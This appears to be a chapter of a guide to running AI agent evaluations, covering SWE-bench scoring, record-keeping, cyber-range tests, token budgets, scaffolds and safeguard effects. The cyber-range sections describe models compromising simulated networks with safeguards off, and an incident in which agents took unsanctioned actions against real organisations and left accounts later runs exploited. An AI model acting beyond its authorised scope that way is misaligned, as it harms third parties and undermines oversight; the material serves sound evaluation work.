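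*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a verifier that did not run properly from one that ran but judges badly. The three checks mainly find the first kind. A test that rejects correct patches can pass all three.

### What happens when a tester drops instances

Some instances may still fail the gold-patch check after the tester tries to repair the setup. Epoch AI dropped 16 Verified instances that proved unreliable, leaving 484, and amended the list of tests for one that it kept. OpenAI used 477 instances for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before it fixed the problems and moved to all 500.

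Excluding the 16 instances usually has little effect on the score. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 Mini's result on the official leaderboard would have been 59.8% without them, compared with 59.9% on the full set. The largest possible difference is 3.2 points, for a model that solves all the other 484 instances and none of the 16. That is unlikely, because 11 of the 16 had each passed in at least one earlier run.

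When a run leaves out some instances, a reader can work out the range of possible scores on the full set. An agent that resolves 387 of the 484 instances scores 80.0%. On all 500, it would score 77.4% if it failed every missing instance and 80.6% if it solved them all. This uncertainty doesn't affect a comparison with a rival that scored 60%, but it matters near the top of the official leaderboard. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found that the median gap between neighbours in the top thirty was one instance.

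Comparing scores from two reduced sets is harder, because the developers may have dropped different instances. A set of 477 and a set of 484 might have only 461 instances in common. Readers can compare the agents on the shared instances only if both developers publish a verdict for each instance, rather than just an overall percentage.

A tester should also choose which instances to drop before seeing any agent's results. Suppose an agent resolves 400 of 500 instances, or 80%, and the tester then finds reasons to exclude 16 that it failed. The score rises to 82.6%, although the agent has resolved no more instances. Each exclusion might be justified, but a tester who looks for faults only in failed instances will miss any faulty instances that the agent resolved.

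### Crashes, timeouts and missing answers

The SWE-bench harness sorts instances that end without a verdict into three categories. An instance is incomplete if the tester supplied no patch for it, empty if the patch contained nothing, and an error if the harness could not produce a result. Errors usually occur because the patch does not apply, the container does not start or the run takes too long.

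Instances with a missing patch, an empty patch or a harness error are not resolved, but whether they lower the score depends on the denominator. In a hypothetical run on the 500 SWE-bench Verified instances, the tester has no patch for 10 and an empty patch for 5. The harness hits errors on another 8 and grades the remaining 477, of which 390 are resolved.

| Denominator | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
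| All instances | 390 / 500 | 78.0% |
| Instances with a submitted patch | 390 / 490 | 79.6% |
| Instances that the harness graded | 390 / 477 | 81.8% |

SWE-bench's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the resolution rate as the number of resolved instances divided by the number submitted. Liu and colleagues count a missing verdict as unresolved and note that the leaderboard scores already imply this. Dividing by all instances is safer, because otherwise an agent could raise its score by skipping hard ones.

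The progress messages can also hide errors. The harness may report "0 failed" at the end of a run even when it could not grade several instances, because that number counts only crashes of the harness itself. The final summary gives the number of errors, and each instance's log gives the cause.

How to handle an error depends on whether the agent or the test setup caused it. An agent that runs out of time or tokens has failed under the rules of the test, although it may still get credit for unfinished work. Epoch AI, for example, submits whatever changes the agent has made when it reaches the token limit. If a container failed to start during grading, the tester should repair the machine and grade the same patch again under a new run name. Running the agent again would give it a second attempt at an instance it might have failed, so the result would no longer be a fair pass@1 score.

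The cause of a timeout during grading is harder to identify, because it could be a slow machine or an endless loop in the agent's patch. EvalScope, another tool for running the benchmark, allows 30 minutes per instance. If the tests finish well within the limit with the gold patch but repeatedly time out with the agent's patch on the same machine, the agent's patch is probably the cause.

### What to save

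Good records let other people check a score without rerunning the agent. Liu and colleagues analysed 254 submissions to SWE-bench leaderboards without running any models, because most submissions recorded whether each instance was resolved. They had to leave out ten submissions to SWE-bench Multimodal that gave only the number of instances resolved. They also found that only 61 of the 134 submissions for SWE-bench Verified had a single usable label for the model, and that some labels used different names for the same model.

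A tester should keep at least the following:

- Every patch, including empty ones and those that did not apply, so that someone can grade them again if a test turns out to be faulty.
- The verdict for every instance, with the test output and the harness's log. The harness writes these to a separate folder for each instance.
- The full transcript of each run, showing the agent's actions and what the tools returned. A patch alone can't show whether the agent worked out the fix or found it somewhere.
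- The exact versions of the model, scaffold, dataset, harness and containers, along with the prompt, the limits and the list of dropped instances. Jarmak recommends tying each verdict to the versions of the patch, the verifier and the environment that produced it.
- The tokens, money and time spent on each run, including failed runs.

### How SWE-bench Pro differs

SWE-bench Pro keeps the basic procedure but gives the agent a fuller description of the task than the original issue. According to Scale AI, people checked every task and added enough context to make it solvable. A difference between an agent's Pro and Verified scores therefore partly reflects the change in instructions.

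The tasks come from 41 repositories, compared with 12 in SWE-bench, so a tester has more environments to set up and check. The tasks often require changes to several files. Grading also has an offline option, and a published score should state whether the tester used it. Outsiders can run the gold-patch and repeat-grading checks only on the public tasks, and have to rely on Scale AI for the held-out and commercial sets.

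## How a cyber-range evaluation is run

In a cyber range, the agent acts on a running network instead of producing a patch that the tester can save and regrade at any time, as in SWE-bench. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as success and keep a record during the run. A run can take many hours and cost hundreds of dollars, so published range results tend to use about ten runs per model.

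### Why evaluators moved on from separate puzzles

AISI still uses puzzles alongside its ranges. In spring 2026, its narrow suite had 95 tasks, covering skills such as cryptography, web security and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines four tiers of task by the experience a person would need. By July 2026, the suite had 96 tasks, and AISI used 70 of them for comparisons with older models.

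| Tier | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks among the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI runs each task several times, usually five, and a tier's score is the average success rate across its tasks. There are only eight expert tasks, so the expert score rises by 12.5 percentage points if one of them goes from never solved to always solved.

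Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives expert-level pass rates from the fuller suite of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four percentages are consistent with 105 runs per model, perhaps five on each of 21 tasks. With 105 runs each, GPT-5.5 would have passed three more than Mythos Preview. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, so the order of the top two is not settled.

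The suite is becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which AISI considers low.

Harder puzzles would have postponed that problem, but they would still have tested one skill at a time. An intruder in a company's network has to carry out dozens of connected steps across many machines, remember what each step revealed and recover when an approach fails. An agent could do well on every type of puzzle and still lose track of what it was doing several hours into an attack.

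### Building the range and setting the rules

An evaluator first builds a network of virtual machines that resembles a small organisation's, with servers, user accounts and separate internal sections.

The designers next decide whether to plant a route through the range. On most ranges they do, leaving a chain of weaknesses that leads from the starting point to the goal. Like a gold patch, the planted route proves that the task has a solution. It also makes the range less realistic, since the agent is looking for weaknesses that were put there to be found. If the designers don't plant a route, a success is stronger evidence of the agent's ability, but a failure is hard to interpret because there may be no way through.

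The designers also divide the planted route into steps and mark the important ones as milestones, so the evaluator can count the steps each run completed and see where it stalled. The count doesn't show why the run stalled. AISI notes that an agent may lack the security skill for the next step or may be unable to keep a long plan going. Someone has to read the transcript to find out which.

The agent's starting access determines what a success shows. AISI's early ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they don't test breaking in from outside. The evaluator must also decide what to tell the agent and whether anyone may help it during the run. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), the attacking agent started with an entry point but no network map or passwords. When it paused during a long session, the operator sent only the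 word "continue". A report should mention even this small intervention, because an agent that stops and waits is not fully autonomous.

The evaluator then sets limits on tokens and time and decides how many runs to do. Agents change the network as they work, so before each run the evaluator restores every machine to a clean state from a saved copy, including the machine the agent works from. Otherwise, an agent could find files or settings left by an earlier one and start partway through the task.

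Long runs also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. In experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues on one commercial range, dropped connections and frozen tools ruined eight of ten runs by Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluator can reasonably exclude such runs if they wrote the exclusion rule in advance and report how many runs it removed. Otherwise it is tempting to find a technical excuse for each of the agent's failures.

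### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The planted route has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps.

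AISI scores each run by the number of steps reached and by whether the agent finished. These are the published completions, with up to 100 million tokens per run:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from AISI's May report. Digital Watch had earlier reported it as 2 of 10. With so few runs, a difference of one or even three completions could easily be due to chance.

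The average number of steps and the number of complete runs are more informative together than either is alone. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its ten runs, or about 220 in total. Its three complete runs account for 96 of those, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or roughly 18 each. Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished, averaged 16. So when Mythos Preview failed, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually did, and most of its lead came from the three complete runs. The averages alone would suggest, probably wrongly, that Mythos Preview is steadily better at every stage.

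Step counts are most useful for models that never finish. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A score that counted only full completions would give both models zero.

Steps on different ranges are not comparable, however. The route through Cooling Tower is less than a quarter as long as the one through The Last Ones, but it went unsolved for longer. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both got stuck in the ordinary IT systems that come before the industrial equipment. Their zeros were therefore almost no evidence of whether they could attack industrial controls, although the range's name could suggest otherwise.

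Both ranges are also easier to attack than a well-run network. They contain known weaknesses, have no defenders and don't penalise an agent for setting off alarms. From the first Mythos Preview results, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

### How the token budget changes the score

On these ranges, agents get further when they can spend more tokens. AISI's research paper on the two ranges, from March 2026, compared seven models at several budgets and found that progress grows with the logarithm of the tokens spent. In other words,

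$$\text{average steps} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the range, and *b* is the number of steps gained from each tenfold increase in tokens.

Suppose an imaginary model averages 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, so *b* is 6. Raising the budget from 100 million to 200 million would add about 1.8 steps, and raising it to a billion would add 6. Each further step takes more tokens than the last, but while this pattern holds, anyone willing to pay for the tokens can get another step. The pattern can't continue forever because the range has only 32 steps, but Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

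A range score therefore means little without its token budget, and a failure shows only that the model did not succeed within that budget. Readers should also compare two models at a token budget that both were given. In the April results, AISI had run some older models 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million, and GPT-4o never had more than 10 million. The curves are therefore based on fewer runs and fewer models at high budgets.

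Runs with equal token budgets can also differ widely in price. AISI estimates that, at July 2026 prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. For an attacker who needs only one success, pass@71 may be a fair way to assess DeepSeek against a single Opus run, but the extra runs help only if some of them succeed. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro reached fewer steps than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was behind the best of its time.

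### Why the range has to be isolated

An agent with open internet access can look for help outside the network it is supposed to attack, and its score then measures something other than the task. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 agent runs in July 2026 with the internet open and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, some of them against real people and organisations. The prompt had named the networks in scope, as OpenAI points out, but these written instructions did not contain the agents. One agent also left accounts and messages on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

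The leftover accounts are a problem for measurement as well as safety. Restoring the range from a saved copy does not erase what an agent left on other people's websites, so later runs were no longer independent repeats of the same test. An agent with an open internet connection can also find published solutions, and using them is a prohibited shortcut in cyber tests.

AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. An evaluator can usually install the tools beforehand and block internet access, but this makes the test less realistic because a human attacker would have the internet. AISI has since said it is adding finer network controls to its ranges, along with monitoring that can stop out-of-scope actions as they happen.

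### Zero Energy, a hardened range with no planted route

The range that AISI reported on in December 2026 had no internet connection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it the institute's hardest so far. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route, so an agent has to find a route the designers did not intend.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Designing, building and securing it took five months. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate systems of Windows accounts, for the company's corporate, management and research parts. Administrators have a dedicated machine for sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts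 its internal traffic, and automated protection software runs on the computers.

Each agent started on a machine connected to this network, without a username or password for the network. AISI told it only the goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part. An agent proved it had done this by recovering a specific secret from the administrator's account. The main score is whether the agent reached the goal, because without a planted route there is no fixed list of steps to count.

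| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would lower the result only slightly, from 11 of 11 to 11 of 12.

Headlines focused on the time of the fastest run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra once finished in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. Its median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. The fastest run helps show how little warning a defender might get, but the median describes the model better. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months spent building the test, but passing a test and building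 one are different tasks, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

Both Astra models solved every run they finished, so the completion rate can't show which is better, but time and cost can. GPT-6.2 Astra was about 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor and cost about 60% less. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens. By comparison, the first version of Mythos Preview had 100 million tokens for each attempt on the much weaker network of The Last Ones, and it failed seven times out of ten.

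AISI also reports that the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. This is a judgement by people who read the transcripts, so it is harder to check than a count of solved runs. But it bears on whether the models were recalling standard methods or working something out, which the count does not measure.

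### What the control model adds

The two perfect scores alone don't show whether the models were strong or the range was easy, because nobody had attempted the range before and AISI can't say exactly how much harder it is than The Last Ones. The evidence that the range is hard comes mainly from GPT-5.6 Sol, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes as the control model.

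Sol, released in July 2026, is capable at security work and had solved 34 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges. It failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which shows that the range was too hard for at least one capable recent model and can distinguish between some strong models.

Sol never solved the range, but AISI notes that it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Its score of zero also doesn't show how close it came. Sol could have been one discovery away in every run, or it could have made no progress. A control model that sometimes succeeded would have made the size of the improvement much easier to estimate. All three models are from OpenAI, and AISI has yet to publish results on this range for other companies' models.

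### What limits the Zero Energy result

Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a real company. As on ExploitBench, the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models could do, not what a customer could get from the public product.

The protection software ran automatically, but no security team or defending AI was watching the network to investigate alerts or shut the intruder out. A real team would have had a median of 15.4 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra, but the test can't show whether the team would have noticed.

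AISI also made a configuration error that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login details, but they could reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test therefore started closer to the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. Sol, the control model, failed despite the error, so the extra access alone was not enough to solve the range. But the Astra models might have needed that access as well as their greater skill. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version.

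Zorz lists further gaps. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for login credentials, because they did not work well inside its virtual machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old forgotten equipment. These network differences could make the range easier or harder to attack than a real network, since a messier network has more weak points but also more to search through.

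Other conditions probably lowered the models' results. A better scaffold, a larger budget or guidance from an experienced person might each have improved them, and AISI describes them as a lower bound on what the models can do.

"Hardened" can also mean different things in different evaluations. In September, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet the same model solved AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Both findings may be right, because Irregular's targets were real products, while AISI's was a simulated company network. A network can have a flaw in how its parts fit together even when each part is secure.

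The main result is that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and some unintended internal access, gained control of the research part of a small, hardened and unmonitored network in all 12 runs. Even with those qualifications, this is a large advance on April 2026, when the best model finished a weakly defended range three times in ten.

### What changes when the range has defenders

To test the missing condition, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacking agent on a range, then ran it again on the same range with AI agents defending. The attacker in these comparisons was always Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the networks came from MHBench, an open-source platform. On those networks, each session lasted 60 minutes and the score was the number of flags captured.

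With Opus 4.6 also defending, the attacker captured this many flags:

| Defence | 6-machine network | 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| One defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central defender in control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The central defender cost under $3 on either network. A single badly placed defender made no difference because the attacker went around it. According to the paper's summary, defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, but that range excludes these weaker placements, against which the attacker still captured 60 to 70% of the flags.

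The zeros overstate the defenders' success. On the larger network, the defenders stopped the attack by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which would also have stopped a real company from operating. A fair defended range needs a second score for whether the company's ordinary services still work. Otherwise, a defender could get the best score by disconnecting everything.

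Results were more mixed on two commercial ranges, where the defender had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and full knowledge of the network. In a military intelligence scenario, the defender reduced the number of machines the attacker compromised from all 16 to none. In a company network, the attacker compromised 45% fewer machines and advanced at about a third of its speed without a defender. When a smaller model, alias2-mini, defended the company network, the attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defence.

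Adding defenders also changes what the score measures, because an attacker's result then depends on the defender's model, permissions and head start. A report therefore has to give these along with the attacker's configuration. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with defenders will stay difficult because better models will improve both sides equally. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. On MHBench, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but defended as well as Opus 4.6, so skill at defence evidently doesn't guarantee skill at attack.

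An evaluator who upgrades the attacker and the defender at the same time can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better attacker or a worse defender. Keeping the same defender from year to year would solve that, but better attackers will eventually beat it every time.

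## Fixing the scaffold, the budget and the machines

An evaluator who changes two parts of a test at once can't tell which one changed the score. Besides the model, the main parts that affect the score are the scaffold, the reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts), the limits on tokens and time, the number of attempts, the test machines, internet access, and any safeguards that can block the model's answers. Researchers have studied the scaffold most, and their results seem to conflict.

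### Scaffolds in public submissions

The largest differences come from public leaderboards. Liu and colleagues grouped SWE-bench Verified submissions from 2023–2025 by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and resolved 168 of the 500 instances in the worst and 317 in the best, a difference of 29.8 percentage points. Among models with at least two scaffolds, the median difference was 15.6 points.

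Each team behind these submissions chose its own prompts, limits and number of attempts, so the scores don't isolate the effect of scaffold design. A team that tunes its agent for months will usually beat one that submits a research prototype, even if the prototype has the better design. The software company EPAM submitted its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and it resolved 198, 277 and 314 instances, a range of 23 percentage points with the same model and scaffold name.

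The submissions also make it hard to tell a strong scaffold from a strong model. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) estimated how much of the variation in agents' ability across 166 submissions came from the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing. The scaffold's share was 38% overall, but 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data can't separate the two for most models. Among the 35 submissions where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to compare, the model accounted for 81% of the variation and the scaffold for 14%. Because that group is small, the scaffold's true share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

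These shares also depend on which models are in the pool. The submissions range from the weak models of 2023 to those of 2026, which helps explain why the model accounts for most of the variation. In a comparison of two leading models of similar ability, the choice of scaffold would matter relatively more.

### Scaffolds in controlled tests

In a controlled test, one team runs the same model on the same tasks in several scaffolds. Vats and Golev (*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*) and Arjmandi both found small gaps between scaffolds this way. Two later tests used more tasks or more scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, with 50 minutes per task and no internet access. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested small open-weight models of the kind a company might run on its own hardware.

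| Test | Models | Scaffolds | Tasks | Gap between each model's best and worst scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus, MiniMax M2.5 | 3 | 50 | 2 and 8 points |
| Arjmandi | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 2 each | 80 | 1.25 points each (the model maker's own scaffold trailed a neutral one for Opus 4.8 and led it for GPT-5.5) |
| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Inkling | 3 | 642 | 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points |
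| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-4.7-Flash, Devstral-Small | 6 | 100 | 44, 28 and 37 points |

Model strength probably explains part of the disagreement. A strong model can work around a clumsy tool, while a weak one may depend on the scaffold for guidance. In the test by Dan and colleagues, the scaffold made little difference to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 but a clear difference to Inkling, the weakest of the three. The two stronger models scored above 95%, which left little room for their results to vary between scaffolds. But the pattern was the same on the 51 hardest tasks, where GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 with every scaffold and Inkling solved between 21 and 32.

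The scaffolds also differ in kind. Zhao and colleagues included Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed series of steps, but left out its usual step of testing candidate patches. They also used different time and step limits for different scaffolds. Both choices may have widened the gaps, but a large gap remains even among the four scaffolds that let the model choose its own actions. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 57 to 63 tasks in three of them and only 22 in the fourth, SWE-agent. But SWE-agent suited GLM-4.7-Flash, which solved 51 tasks in it, its joint best result.

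The small gaps are less certain than they look, because two of the tests had few tasks. The 8-point gap that Vats and Golev found is consistent with a true difference anywhere from zero to 18 points. An average can also hide effects that cancel out. On Arjmandi's 61 repository tasks, Opus 4.8 did 9 points worse in Anthropic's scaffold than in the neutral one, but on the 19 programming-contest tasks it did 23.7 points better. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the finding needs to be replicated. Of the 80 tasks, 24 were included because Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents had got different results on them in an earlier round, so the sample was not random.

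The evidence suggests an average difference of a few points for a leading model in a mature scaffold with generous limits, and possibly more on one type of task. A tester should try at least two scaffolds before concluding that a small model can't do the work.

Scaffolds differ more in cost, but the 40-fold gap in token use that Vats and Golev found should be treated with caution. Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in the scaffold Goose and about 1.15 million in OpenCode. The Goose figure is only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems very low for an agent that normally rereads its history at every turn. Vats and Golev mention that part of the gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. Arjmandi corrected an earlier version of his paper because his software had counted some of the neutral scaffold's tokens twice. After the correction, the neutral scaffold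 cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus 4.8 and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5, although the Opus ratio is uncertain because some usage records are missing. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three.

### Effort, steps, time and attempts

More reasoning effort usually helps, but it uses more tokens and time, so it can push a run over its limits. The highest setting is not always the best. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 notes that Fable did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than "max". Each company defines its own settings, so "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning for different models.

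Step limits can have a large effect on scores. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model writing individual functions inside the Django project scored 39.6 with a limit of 10 steps and 63.5 with a limit of 75. Running out of steps was probably the main cause of failure at the lower limit.

A model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, is another limit. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a window of only 20,480 tokens and eight minutes for each of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent solved 43 tasks with the full conversation history, and 72 with a scaffold that shortened old tool results and stepped in when the agent repeated itself. Many current models have far larger windows, so this result shows how much a scaffold can matter when the window is small, not how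 much it adds in an ordinary run.

The rule for grading runs that reach the time limit can reverse a comparison between scaffolds. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed at that point. With Opus 4.8, the neutral scaffold reached the limit in 32 of 160 runs, and 11 of those 32 patches passed. Anthropic's scaffold reached it once. Counting every timed-out run as a failure would lower the neutral scaffold's score from 50.0% to 43.1% and leave Anthropic's at 48.8%, turning the neutral scaffold's 1.25-point lead into a deficit of more than 5 points.

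A second attempt also made more difference than the choice between these two scaffolds. With each scaffold, Opus 4.8 solved 56.3% of tasks at least once in two runs. Some scaffolds make several attempts internally and submit only the one they rank highest, so anyone reporting a "one attempt" result should say whether the scaffold did this.

### Why a low token budget can hide a capability

Suppose a model can break into a certain server but needs about 20 million tokens to do it. If each attempt is limited to 10 million tokens, the model will fail however many attempts it gets. Ten attempts would use 100 million tokens and produce a score of zero, the same score as a model that could not break in at any limit. Two attempts with a limit of 50 million each would use no more tokens in total and would probably reveal the capability.

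*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI, describes a joint study of this problem by AISI and Irregular. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both let the agents condense their history so that long runs fit in the context window.

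All the models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and were still improving at budgets where older ones had levelled off. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as failures. As on AISI's cyber ranges, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

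A single run with the larger budget was affordable. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. But reliable results need many tasks and several repeats, so the total cost rises quickly. One way to choose a budget is to compare the cost per success at several token limits, dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. The cost per success is high when the limit is so low that almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

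A simpler check is to look at when successful runs finish. If some finish just before the limit, the limit is probably too low to show what the model can do.

The study covered only cyber tasks, and AISI cites results from METR, an independent evaluator, which suggest that some software engineering tasks may not benefit in the same way. The samples were also too small to give precise success rates. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt claims that a model lacks a dangerous skill when the test budget was small. But for a claim about a product whose customers will pay at most $5 per bug, a $5 limit is right, even if the model could fix more bugs for $50.

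### Memory, processors and network access

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much the test machines affect results. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic had guaranteed each task exactly this much and allowed no more, so a brief spike in memory use could kill a run that was going well. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings, from this strict limit to no limit.

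Machine-related failures fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times the recommendation, the success rate hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. With no limit, it rose by almost 4 more points while machine failures fell by only 1.6 points, because the extra memory helped agents solve tasks, for example by letting them install large software libraries or run heavy tests. This benefit accounts for most of the 6-point gap between the strict and unlimited settings.

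SWE-bench needs less memory, and the effect on its scores was smaller. On 227 problems with ten runs each, five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the maximum separately, with the maximum high enough to prevent accidental crashes but not so high that it changes the score. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a maximum of three times the recommended amount worked. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the machines are known to match.

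Scores can differ even when the settings are the same. GPT-5.5 scored 81% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when the benchmark's maintainers ran it in mini-SWE-agent, and 83% when Anthropic ran the same configuration on its own machines. In OpenAI's scaffold it scored 83.4%. Chance may explain the difference between the two mini-SWE-agent scores, since Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

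Network access can matter far more than memory. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, restricted internet access and removed later project history from SWE-bench Pro tasks so agents could no longer look up published fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between them grew from 12.4 to 19.0 points. Cursor made both changes together, so these figures don't show how much of the drop came from restricting internet access alone.

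### Safeguards: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic confirms that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same trained model, with the same weights. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other topics. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3%. Both ran in mini-SWE-agent at high effort, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, a safeguard was triggered and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 did the rest of the work. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%.

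If Fable did as well as Mythos in the trials without a fallback, it must have done about 18 points worse in the others (3.7 divided by 0.209). That is much more than the 5.3 points by which Opus 4.8 trailed Mythos overall. The safeguards may have affected the tasks on which Mythos has its largest advantage, or switching models partway through may itself hurt performance. The overall 3.7-point gap may also be partly due to chance, since it amounts to only about 16 trials out of 445.

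Fable's score also depends on how the tester reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, another model takes over automatically. The programming interface, which most outside testers use, blocks the request by default. Fable could have scored at most 79.1% if each of those blocked trials had counted as a failure. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, outside evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable alone and a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. The practical score is more useful to a customer and the pure score to someone studying the model, as long as the report also gives the number of affected trials.

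The safeguards made almost no difference to ordinary bug-fixing. Mythos scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and Fable scored 80%. A buyer could use either score for that kind of work, but a security team that relied on Mythos's cyber results would expect too much of Fable.

### One scaffold for all models, or the best for each

There are two sound ways to choose scaffolds for a comparison. Running every model in the same simple scaffold shows how the models compare with the same software around them. Using the best available scaffold for each model shows what each one can do with good support. Epoch AI notes that measuring frontier capabilities requires leading products such as Claude Code, but that both approaches involve trade-offs, especially in reproducibility.

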